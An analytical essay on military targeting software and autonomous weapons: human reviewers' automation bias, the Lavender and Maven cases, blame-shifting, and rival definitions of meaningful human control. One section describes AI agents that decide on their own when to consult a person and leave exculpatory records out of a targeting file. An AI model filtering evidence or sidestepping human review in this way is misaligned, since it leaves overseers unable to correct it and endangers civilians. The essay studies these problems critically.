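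People seem warier of a machine's advice when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants who received a robot's advice often doubted its moral authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one participant wrote. This wariness may offer little protection in practice, because targeting software usually presents its output as fact. A 90% match with a known fighter doesn't look like moral advice, even though somebody had to decide that 90% was enough to justify killing.

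### Twenty seconds for each person

Suppose the army adds a reviewer to approve each strike in the town of 10,000, where the classifier flagged 95 fighters and 99 civilians. At 20 seconds per person, the reviewer can get through all 194 in about 65 minutes.

The result depends on what the reviewer can recognise in that time. With made-up rejection rates, the possibilities look like this:

| The reviewer rejects | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Share of approved people who are fighters |
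|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 20% of everybody, at random | 76 | 79 | 49% |
| 20% of the civilians and no fighters | 95 | 79 | 55% |
| 70% of the civilians and no fighters | 95 | 30 | 76% |

The second reviewer turns down 39 people and might look conscientious in the army's records, but the approved list is no more accurate than before. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is exercising judgement. To make the list more accurate, the reviewer has to reject civilians at a higher rate than fighters.

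Even the best reviewer in the table approves strikes on 30 civilians. In all four cases, an army could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike.

### Lavender

The best-known real case is Lavender, software that Israel's army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and according to the report, officers often checked little more than whether the target was male. The army reportedly knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

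Lavender was a decision-support system, so a person approved each strike. But if the report is accurate, that person was unlikely to catch most mistakes. Checking the target's sex would reveal an error if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who shared a fighter's name.

The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, also think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

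These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require independent checks while some of its officers skip them. The public record doesn't establish how long reviewers usually took. The claim comes from unnamed officers, the denial comes from the accused army, and neither side has published logs of review times.

Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, the reviewer may not have made the most important decision. A commander who lowers the confidence threshold for a strike adds people to the target list, some of whom will be civilians. The officer who later approves one name has no say in that change. Better reviewers would help, but finding out who decided on a strike also requires finding out who set the threshold.

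### Targeting in the war with Iran

The American military reportedly used AI extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. In earlier work with the system, an army unit needed only about twenty people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than two thousand in Iraq in 2003. This leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

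During the war, a strike hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault.

The public evidence does not establish that AI played any part in the strike, though some commentators have blamed it. The military used AI during the war, but that doesn't show that AI chose this target or supplied the mistaken information. Members of Congress have asked the Pentagon what part AI played.

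The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. If so, whatever the software did, a person decided on the strike that hit the school, and human approval did not prevent it. Some targeting experts hope more automation could catch such errors, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and alerting a person to anything odd.

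Bloomberg also reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, but it also anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then supervise actions instead of approving them, an arrangement that worked badly for the Patriot crews.

### The moral crumple zone

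An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18, on the grounds that he could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board already knew the outcome and the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such an officer a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the institutions behind it.

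Adding an approver seems to close the responsibility gap. If the drone that killed nine surrendering soldiers had needed a lieutenant's approval, investigators would have had someone to hold responsible. But if the lieutenant had 20 seconds and a picture in which the white sheet looked like camouflage netting, blaming him would be no fairer than blaming nobody. It might be worse, because the army could stop looking for the people who tested the drone only in dry weather.

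Some operators deserve the blame they get and are not in a crumple zone. An officer who had clear footage of the sheet, ten minutes to study it and the authority to refuse would deserve blame for approving the strike without looking. To tell the two cases apart, investigators need to know what the officer could see and do at the time. If an army doesn't record this, it can easily blame the last person who touched the controls.

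Even the term "automation bias" can shift blame from senior officers to operators, because it implies that the fault is in the operator's mind. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault.

### What makes a review better

Adding a person doesn't automatically improve a decision. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. So the case for human review as a way of catching errors may weaken as software improves, even if people still want a human involved for other reasons.

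Reviewers need to know which situations make the software likely to fail. A general warning isn't enough, since Holbrook's robot told everyone that it was fallible and people still deferred to it. The Patriot crews needed to know about particular kinds of misclassification and to practise on them. After the shootings, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training with confusing and surprising scenarios.

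Kahn and colleagues cite a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An army could counter this by adding files it knows to be wrong to the reviewer's queue, much as airport security services add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. This would help keep reviewers alert and let the army measure whether they reject 70% of the wrong targets or 20%.

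Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in both the aircraft and robot experiments answered before they received any advice, and many still changed their answers. Answering first probably helps only if the reviewer has good enough evidence to form a well-founded view.

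That evidence also has to be independent of the software's. Suppose a second person reviews the 125 people whom the best reviewer in the table approved, 30 of whom are civilians. If she uses different sources and also rejects 70% of the civilians, about 9 remain. If she looks at the same photographs and makes the same mistakes, all 30 remain, so a second approval can add little protection.

Reviewing 194 people at ten minutes each would take one person more than 32 hours, and some of the fighters would have moved by then. To avoid that delay, an army can hire more reviewers, attack fewer people or accept worse reviews, and it will be tempted to choose the last if it wants its software mainly for speed.

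### When AI agents prepare the file

A careful reviewer can still approve a bad strike if the important choices came before the review. Davidovic argues that AI agents will make this common. These agents are programs built around a large language model that can plan a task, use other tools and revise their plans as they go.

In one of her examples, a commander suspects that a hostage is in one of several lorries and asks the agent which one. The agent combines the available sensor data and names the most likely lorry. It could also send a drone for more footage, discount a camera that had been unreliable, or accept a lower level of confidence. The designers of conventional software decide in advance when it consults a person, but with an agent, the language model determines this.

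Davidovic compares the person who gives final approval to a prosecutor who doesn't know about a suspect's alibi because a police officer left it out. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's omission explains why an innocent person is in court. Davidovic thinks human judgement must be part of the explanation for a strike. She thinks approving a target from material an agent has selected doesn't meet this standard, and calls it "window-dressing".

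This goes too far if it means that nobody can exercise judgement over evidence that something else has filtered. Generals rely on summaries from their staff, who also leave things out. A general can question the staff, and a reviewer could similarly examine an agent's records if the agent kept adequate ones and there was time to read them. Davidovic doubts that people could keep up and expects they would need another AI to check the first. Whether she is right will depend on how fast armies run these systems and how much they let reviewers see.

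Davidovic writes that armies already use such agents in some forms, including to combine battlefield data and for targeting, though she finds the extent of this use unclear. She knows of no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, is built around one. The Pentagon has announced a network of AI agents to support commanders' decisions, including those on targeting, and says that human judgement will remain at the centre.

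An agent might prepare a file on a man whom a drone has filmed digging beside a road at night. The file would contain the footage and a record of his call to a known fighter. It might omit a payroll list showing that he repairs pipes for the water company, because the agent gave old documents little weight. A reviewer could spend an hour on that file without finding anything wrong. To save him, she would need access to the original records and a reason to search them.

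## What makes human control meaningful

A person can be in the loop without having much control over who dies, as when a reviewer approves a strike from an incomplete file or an operator has half a second to press a button. People who want a human involved in killing therefore usually ask for *meaningful human control*, which is involvement good enough to satisfy the moral and legal objections to fully automated killing. They disagree about what would be good enough, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* describes the content of the requirement as "far from settled".

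### A dispute about British policy

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and the law. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 paper from his ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that could fire based on its own sensors, without human input. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the system had properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

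Article 36 (2013) argued that the ministry's paper cast doubt on the minister's promise. Somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, and the group thought this alone was clearly not enough. It called for meaningful human control over *individual attacks*. The operator would need information about the target area, the reason for proposing each target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the result.

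Article 36 (2016) later based the idea on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is happening, doesn't really have control. So there must be substantial human control. The word "meaningful" marks that threshold but doesn't define it. The group intended the phrase to structure a debate. Article 36 (2015) told delegates in Geneva that the concept was not a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons, and that it would be very difficult to show that anyone had meaningful control over one.

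### One munition and a public road

Several writers have since proposed conditions for meaningful control, and one case helps to compare them. Suppose a major releases a loitering munition over a square of farmland, five kilometres on each side. For 30 minutes it scans for the radar signals of enemy air-defence vehicles, and it attacks the first one it recognises. It has one warhead and no camera, and nobody can call it back after launch. That morning, scouts found three radar vehicles and no civilians in the square, though a public road runs through it. The makers have tested the munition thoroughly against this type of radar, and the major has trained with it.

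Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how people control existing weapons and identified three components:

- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

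An investigator could check these conditions against the scouts' report, the test results and the major's training record. The major seems to meet them, since she decided to use the weapon and none of them clearly requires her to choose the particular vehicle. But applying the conditions to this case may stretch them beyond their purpose. CNAS (2015), the American think tank that published the paper, presented them as a way to understand control over weapons that are *not* autonomous, and took no position on whether the concept of meaningful human control was useful or necessary.

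The major does not exercise meaningful human control on a stricter reading. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) uses the phrase to mean control over selecting and engaging targets, and here the munition selects the vehicle.

Article 36's position is less clear. It accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, provided that the attack has boundaries and a person makes a legal judgement about it. Its example is a commander attacking a group of fighting vehicles, which might be reasonable if they are all in a limited area that the commander knows about. As the area grows, the commander knows less about it, and the law doesn't define how much knowledge is enough. Article 36 adds that people may also need a way to stop a weapon that operates for longer. The major can't stop her weapon, so her control is doubtful.

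Article 36 also argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer duration both reduce control. Duration matters more than one might expect. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in half an hour, so an ambulance that is 30 kilometres from the square at launch could be inside it before the munition's time runs out. To be sure that nobody will arrive, the major would need to know about an area of up to

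*5² + (4 × 5 × 30) + (π × 30²) ≈ 3,450 square kilometres.*

The square itself covers only 25 square kilometres. If the munition searched for five minutes instead of thirty, she would have to know about an area of about 200 square kilometres. Roads bend, so the real areas would be smaller, but cutting the search time to a sixth cuts the area to roughly a seventeenth.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of responsibility. In this theory, people have *guidance control* over an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would brake if a child ran into the road is guiding the car even when no child appears.

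Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over machines. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, the system's actions must always be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its use.

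The major meets the tracing condition if she understands the munition and knows that she will have to answer for the strike. The munition fails the tracking condition because it responds to whether a hostile radar is transmitting, but not to whether the radar's crew has surrendered or a farmer's family is sheltering beside the vehicle. Either fact would give the major a reason to stop. The munition fails even if neither happens, because the condition concerns how the munition would respond if one did.

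Wood (2026), who disagrees with the two philosophers, reports that they reach a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in general. They think such weapons are likely to fail because the weapons can't follow the reasoning the law requires and aren't flexible enough to adjust to their surroundings.

### Limits on use

The ICRC wants to restrict the circumstances of use so that the weapon has fewer events to respond to. It has proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with supervision that lets a person intervene and switch the weapon off.

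In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as military radars. It also wanted to prohibit weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile represents a person. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, and it feared that police forces would start using such weapons.

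The major's munition meets the requirement on target type, and its scale is small because it has only one warhead. Limiting it to half an hour over 25 square kilometres of fields might be strict enough if there were no road. But the major doesn't know who will use the road, so she can't be sure, as the ICRC requires, that every possible strike would be lawful. She also can't supervise the munition. Her use of it therefore doesn't meet the requirements, though it might if the road were closed and the munition had a video link and an abort command.

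If the major only closed the road, the ICRC's limits would no longer be a problem, but the tracking condition would, because the munition would not respond to a surrender. A link could help with that too, since she and the munition could together respond to what she saw.

### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood argues that some versions of meaningful human control amount to bans. If a person must be involved in every attack, no weapon with a human out of the loop can qualify, however carefully people use it. Such a rule would also exclude many missile defences.

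Wood would instead ask whether the weapon carries out what its user has decided. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop. A weapon is *will-extending* if a competent user, who knows its limits and can reasonably foresee what it will do, uses it to achieve their own aim. A system is *will-offloading* if people defer to it and stop making the choice themselves.

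One of Wood's examples closely resembles the major's case. A soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and sends an autonomous weapon that can't reliably distinguish tanks from bulldozers. He sends it at night, when he expects few bulldozers to be out. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood thinks the soldier still had meaningful control, because he knew the risk and chose to take it. By the same reasoning, the major also had meaningful control. Wood makes an exception for weapons that keep learning in the field.

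Wood's main example of will-offloading is decision-support software. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends has handed over his judgement, even though he makes the final choice on every strike. So Wood might find that a carefully launched Harpy is under meaningful human control while a strike approved in seconds from a list is not, which reverses the ranking that loop labels would give.

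Wood uses a thermostat to argue against the tracking condition. Suppose he has set his office to 72°F (22°C), and a visiting colleague with a medical condition needs it warmer. The thermostat can't respond to this reason, but Wood still controls it; he has merely forgotten about his colleague.

Wood is right that people can control tools that don't respond to many of their reasons. But he also says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that users be able to foresee the outcome. It also sets the bar for control so low that showing a weapon is under meaningful control tells us almost nothing about whether anyone may use it. Wood accepts that other legal and moral rules could still forbid the use. But Article 36 wanted the phrase "meaningful human control" to identify the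 human involvement that makes a use of force acceptable, and Wood's version can't do that by itself.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would drop the word "control". They take it to mean that an operator directly oversees a machine and can intervene, which may be impossible when an enemy jams the communications link. Waiting for the operator can also waste the machine's speed. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that people give autonomous weapons directives in advance, much as patients leave instructions for their future medical care.

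Hepworth and colleagues base their own version on *mission command*, a practice that many Western armies profess. The commander states a mission's purpose, its limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose. Here the subordinate would be a machine autonomous enough to interpret the commander's intent, and its designers would have to build in ethical constraints. It would also have to communicate in both directions, so that the commander could check its interpretation.

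The major's munition fails because it can match a radar signal but can't interpret an intention. A more capable one might accept an order to silence the radars before noon while avoiding medical vehicles and staying inside the square, and then repeat it back to her.

Hepworth and colleagues' worked example is a medical evacuation, not an attack. A robotic vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital must consult the commander about any deviation that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through. It takes the detour because the commander's main aim is to save the soldier, and the commander approves this afterwards.

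This flexibility is welcome in an ambulance, but a munition with the same flexibility might follow a departing radar vehicle out of its square and into a village. The commander's later approval would not help anyone it killed there. A weapon therefore needs some limits that it may not break, even when breaking them would serve the mission.

### An ambulance convoy enters the square

In a version of this case with one fact changed, four ambulances carrying wounded people drive into the square twelve minutes after launch and stop beside one of the radar vehicles. The vehicle's radar starts transmitting. The munition will not select an ambulance, but it is about to attack the vehicle right next to them. Nobody told the major that a convoy was coming.

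This is how the accounts seem to apply, before and after the convoy arrives:

| Does the major have meaningful control? | No convoy | Convoy beside the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | No, the munition selects the vehicle | No, for the same reason |
| Article 36 | Doubtful, because she can't stop it | No, her judgement is out of date and she can't revise it |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | Yes, if what she knew at launch was enough |
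| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, it meets tracing but not tracking | No, and now the failure may kill people |
| ICRC | No, the road is open and nobody supervises | No, for the same reasons |
| Wood | Yes | Yes, though she may have been negligent |
| Hepworth and colleagues | No, it can't interpret her intent | No, though a more capable munition might hold off |

The convoy changes only one verdict, from "doubtful" to "no." Most of the others depend on facts already settled at launch, such as what the major knew or what the munition could respond to. The safeguards were missing before the ambulances arrived, though the ambulances make their absence matter.

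Other people's knowledge may also matter. If a hospital had announced the convoy to the army's headquarters and nobody had passed the message on, the major would have lacked information she needed and would probably have failed Horowitz and Scharre's second condition. Wood might still say that the major controlled the munition and blame the deaths on a failure of precautions.

Suppose instead that the munition has a camera and a working link, and that the major has time to see the ambulances and abort the strike. She could then satisfy Article 36's wish for timely intervention and the ICRC's demand for supervision. She and the weapon might also meet the tracking condition, because together they would respond to the convoy. Human Rights Watch might still object that she had not chosen the target. But much of the disagreement would disappear, and it would return if an enemy jammed the link,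 so it seems to be mainly about whether somebody must be able to respond to events after launch.

### Is the phrase too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. Even what people are supposed to control is unclear. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), asked whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

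Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states said what it required. That is true, but the major still can't tell from the phrase "meaningful human control" alone whether she may launch, and the people who have tried to define it would give her different answers.

Their conditions are much more definite than the phrase. An inspector can find out how long the munition flies, whether it has an abort command and what the major knew about the road. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook similarly proposes a test with three factors: time, geography and discernment. People would still have to decide how much time or area is too much, but the law already requires commanders to judge what is "feasible" and what harm is "excessive" without numerical limits. Vagueness is therefore a good objection to a treaty that contains only the phrase, but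 a weaker one to a treaty that lists conditions.

### Does existing law already require it?

Some people think meaningful human control is only a principle for designing and using weapons to comply with existing law. Others think it is an additional requirement, so a weapon could be illegal even if its use complied with every other rule. Horowitz and Scharre ask the second group what problem would remain in that case, and list three possible answers: nobody might be accountable for a malfunction, people might no longer make the moral judgements themselves, and a weapon that is lawful when it works might do enormous damage when it fails.

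Article 36 gives a more legal answer. The law requires people to judge each attack, but it doesn't say how large an attack can be. An army could describe a week-long search of a whole province as one attack and have one officer assess it once. A requirement of meaningful control would help to stop armies from defining an attack so broadly. Wood, who opposes Article 36 on much else, also says that an "attack" in law can be a larger concerted effort, not just a single strike. His reading, if correct, supports Article 36's concern.

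Under the British doctrine paper's interpretation, existing law allowed an aircraft to attack without human authorisation, which is further evidence that the requirement isn't redundant. Article 36 presented the government with a dilemma. If existing law already prohibited such weapons, Britain should say so and support a treaty that made this explicit. If it didn't, Britain's promise of human control went beyond the law, and a new rule would add something. This is a good argument against a government that has made such a promise, but one that hasn't could answer that no new rule is needed.

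### Does it demand more than we ask of artillery?

Wood points out that a gunner has no control over a shell in flight. If control had to continue until impact, long-range artillery and self-guiding missiles would be inherently problematic. He thinks this conclusion is clearly wrong.

Most of the conditions above can treat shells and loitering munitions differently without applying a double standard. If a shell is in the air for one minute, a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can cover one kilometre before the shell lands. The gunner therefore needs information on roughly three square kilometres around the point of impact, while the major needs it for as many as 3,450. Both should know who might be there when the weapon strikes, but the gunner can find out much more easily. Article 36 similarly suggests that systems that operate for longer may need a way to be stopped. Artillery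 would also rightly do badly by this standard if a battery spent all night firing at a map reference that scouts had last checked the previous morning.

Anti-tank mines, which Wood also considers clearly acceptable in principle, are a harder comparison because they can wait for months. But soldiers can fence and mark a minefield so that ambulance drivers know to stay out. The major can't put up signs around her square without warning the radar crews that she is about to attack.

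## How much human involvement each argument requires

An engineer laying mines, a gunner and the major with her loitering munition all make a decision before anybody dies. Whether that decision is enough depends on which objection to fully automated killing one accepts, because the objections need different things from a person. Four arrangements cover most of what people have proposed:

- A person approves each strike.
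- A person supervises the weapon and has a workable veto, with enough time, enough information and a working link.
- A person authorises the weapon beforehand within narrow limits, such as one warhead, a few square kilometres and ten minutes.
- A person authorises the weapon beforehand within wide limits, such as two hundred drones over a city for three days.

People can do any of these badly, but we will assume for now that they do them well, to find the least involvement that would meet each argument.

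### What the arguments need from a person

The legal argument requires a person to assess each strike beforehand. The ICRC wants users to assess every possible strike because, in its view, each one is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. An officer can do this for a munition that hits only tanks in a valley with no civilians, but not for drones that may attack anyone armed in a city. Narrow limits on targets and location can therefore satisfy the legal argument, at least when the targets are military objects. The ICRC would add a human veto where feasible, and otherwise a self-destruct or self-disarming mechanism.

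The responsibility argument requires a person who knew the risk and was free to refuse it. An officer who launches a well-tested munition within narrow limits fits that description. If the weapon might encounter almost anything, nobody knows what risk they are accepting.

The dignity arguments require different kinds of human involvement. If the wrong is that no person chose the victim, somebody has to approve each strike. A veto may not be enough, because letting a machine's choice stand isn't obviously the same as choosing. If a killing needs good reasons behind it, an officer can have them at launch, provided they hold for everyone the weapon might kill. If somebody must still be able to show mercy, a veto is enough, but limits set at launch are not, because they leave nobody able to spare a man seen running along a trench holding up his trousers.

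Among the arguments from consequences, the one about accidental escalation requires people who can keep up with the weapons, so a workable veto might be enough. The argument that a few people could kill thousands requires more than a veto, because one operator with a veto can let a great many strikes go ahead by doing nothing.

| | Approval of each strike | Workable veto | Narrow limits | Wide limits |
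|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal compliance** | Enough, if the approver has good evidence | Usually enough, though a doubtful strike goes ahead by default | Enough for military objects away from civilians, but not for people | Not enough, nobody can assess every possible strike |
| **Responsibility** | Enough, if the approver could have known better | Enough, somebody could have stopped the strike | Enough, if tests have established the risk | Not enough, nobody knows the risk |
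| **Dignity: a person must choose the victim** | Enough, if the approver really chooses | Doubtful, the machine still chooses | Not enough, unless the limits pick out particular targets | Not enough, the machine picks everyone |
| **Dignity: someone must have good reasons** | Enough, the approver can have a reason to attack this person | Enough, if the operator has a reason to let the attack proceed | Enough, if the reasons for launching cover every likely victim | Not enough, the reasons may not fit those who die |
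| **Dignity: someone must be able to show mercy** | Enough, if the approver can see the person | Enough, on the same condition | Not enough, nobody can respond to the victim | Not enough, and the decision may be days old |
| **Consequences: accidental escalation** | Enough, attacks slow to human speed | Enough, if operators can keep up | Partly, the limits contain an accident | Not enough, a battle could start unnoticed |
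| **Consequences: a few people kill many** | Helps most, each strike takes somebody's time | Helps little, one operator can watch many weapons | Helps only if each launch needs its own approval | Doesn't help, ten people could launch a thousand drones |

The strictest argument that someone accepts and that applies to the case determines how much human involvement a killing needs. Someone persuaded only by the legal and responsibility arguments could accept narrow limits as enough for attacks on tanks. Someone who also thinks that a person must choose each victim would require more, even if the limits satisfy the law. None of the four arrangements does much to address the worry that unmanned weapons make wars easier to start.

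### High control by default

Amoroso and Tamburrini combine the legal, responsibility and dignity arguments in one model. They think a person's control of a weapon is meaningful only if that person does three jobs.

The person must act as a *fail-safe*, stopping a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. This job would still be necessary if weapons became more accurate on average, because machines make mistakes that people easily avoid. In tests designed to fool it, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

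The person must also bear *accountability*, which means they must know enough about the attack and have enough control over it for a court to convict them if it is a crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini deny that a state could make up for the lack of a guilty person by paying for all the damage. Compensation would repair the loss without a court declaring, through a criminal conviction, that somebody did wrong.

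Finally, the person must act as the *moral agent*, so that no machine makes decisions about the life, limb or property of people in a war, including enemy soldiers.

To make sure that somebody does all three jobs, they would set a high default. A person must choose the targets, either unaided or from several that software suggests. Armies could use less control only where states had agreed on an exception for a particular weapon and use. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest these exceptions:

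- For purely defensive weapons that shoot only at objects, a person may supervise and have a veto.
- If people chose the targets during planning, software may select them again during the attack, and a person then approves each strike after confirming that nothing relevant has changed.
- Software may also select people, or vehicles and buildings with people inside, in places such as deserts and the high seas where there are no civilians. A person must approve each strike, so that somebody checks whether the enemy has surrendered or is wounded.

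These arguments would require more human involvement if a weapon loiters, learns or works in a swarm. They rule out weapons that attack without any further human involvement, unless the attack is so limited in space and time that a person has in effect chosen the targets. A salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks passes this test, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

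The British Brimstone missile does not meet this requirement when the crew sends it to search a marked-out area for targets. An earlier version worked only in this way, which conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a change that would let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as a sign that even the users of such weapons have doubts about them. The request is modest evidence for that, because rules written for a war fought among civilians don't show what the air force would have accepted where no civilians were present.

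The default matters most for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and permit the rest under strict conditions. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, any weapon that states had not discussed would need a high level of human control. This is safer, but a useful new defence against missiles would have to wait for an agreement, which a rival state might deliberately delay.

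### Miller's line between supervised and unsupervised weapons

Miller would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop. He prefers that a human approve each strike, but would allow some supervised weapons for jobs that can't be done that way. He argues that software cannot recognise a moral property such as innocence and can only follow physical stand-ins for it. For example, a programmer might tell a weapon to shoot only at armed bipeds in light-blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. Such a rule will sometimes pick out the wrong person, so somebody who understands its purpose has to control the weapon.

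Miller describes three situations in which supervision might be acceptable. In the easiest case, the operator has enough time and information to judge every attack before it happens.

In another case, so many attackers arrive at once that nobody could judge each one, as when a large force of crewed fighter aircraft attacks. An operator can still judge whether to start the defence and can stop it at any moment. Miller thinks this defence may be justified even though the aircraft might turn out to belong to an ally.

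The hardest case is a single attacker close to civilians. The operator could physically stop the weapon but has no time to make an informed judgement, and if the attacker gets through, a very large number of innocent people will die. Miller regards this as a moral dilemma whose answer may vary with the setting, and he doesn't rule out the weapon.

This last case weakens the line he draws. An operator who can press a button but can't form a judgement has no workable veto and adds almost nothing to the commander's decision to activate the weapon. Using the weapon can then be justified only if the stakes are very high and a mistake is unlikely. Both could also be true of an unsupervised weapon.

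Miller finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon that people can't override, but one reason is that jamming can disable an override. His argument still supports fitting an override wherever one would work, but that is a weaker requirement than banning every weapon without one.

### When limits set in advance are enough

Wood thinks an officer can have meaningful control without any contact with the weapon after launch. Some of the limits he has in mind are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The officer chooses other limits, such as the hour of the attack and the evidence the weapon needs before it fires. If radar, engine noise and ground vibrations can't rule out that the target is a bulldozer, the officer could also require a camera match, or load a list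 of markings that identify things the weapon must never attack.

These measures meet much of what the legal and responsibility arguments require. Amoroso and Tamburrini nearly concede this when they make room for severe limits on space and time. But they reject the view, which they attribute to the Dutch government, that planning is generally enough. They object that after the launch the state still owes civilians care but can no longer act on what happens to them. This objection is serious for a version of the Harpy that can search for nine hours, but much weaker for a munition that flies for ten minutes over a desert.

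Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, since he sees no point in discussing rules for people who will ignore them. But many armies fall somewhere between scrupulous and lawless. An army that finds no tanks in its three-kilometre square may widen the square to five kilometres the next day and ten the day after, with a plausible reason each time. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would require such an army to get other states' agreement first, which guards against gradual loosening better than the judgement of the officer who wants the tanks destroyed.

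### Targeting people and targeting objects

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's legal protection can change quickly and surrender is hard to recognise. For example, some states treat a white flag as a sign of surrender and others as a request to talk. By contrast, a tank normally remains a military objective whatever its crew intends.

The ICRC adds that using a swarm that can't recognise when people are surrendering or wounded might break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also points out that existing law often protects people more strongly than equipment. Treaties prohibit anti-personnel mines but not all anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers that damage equipment.

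The dignity argument fits this distinction less neatly, because tanks have crews. The ICRC's position paper (2021) quotes a study by Boulanin and colleagues, who accept that similar ethical concerns could arise over military aircraft, vehicles and buildings with people inside. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) also said that such concerns might limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life.

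A defender of the distinction could reply that a tank's crew can climb out and walk away. A weapon that targets only tanks won't pursue them, whereas a man whose own body matches the target profile has no such escape. That gives tank crews a real way to stop fighting, even against a crude machine, but it helps only those who have some warning. If a person must choose each victim, crew members who die inside the tank have the same complaint as the sentry on the ridge.

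### A ship, a desert and a town

A warship's automatic gun shoots at incoming missiles. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds, and several may come at once. If a person had to approve every shot, the ship might sink before they decided. Supervision by a crew that can switch the gun off satisfies all the arguments that apply. The crew know what is in the surrounding sea and sky, someone is responsible for leaving the gun on, and a missile has nobody aboard who could be wronged. Narrow limits might be enough even without supervision if the gun fired only at fast objects approaching the ship in an empty stretch of ocean.

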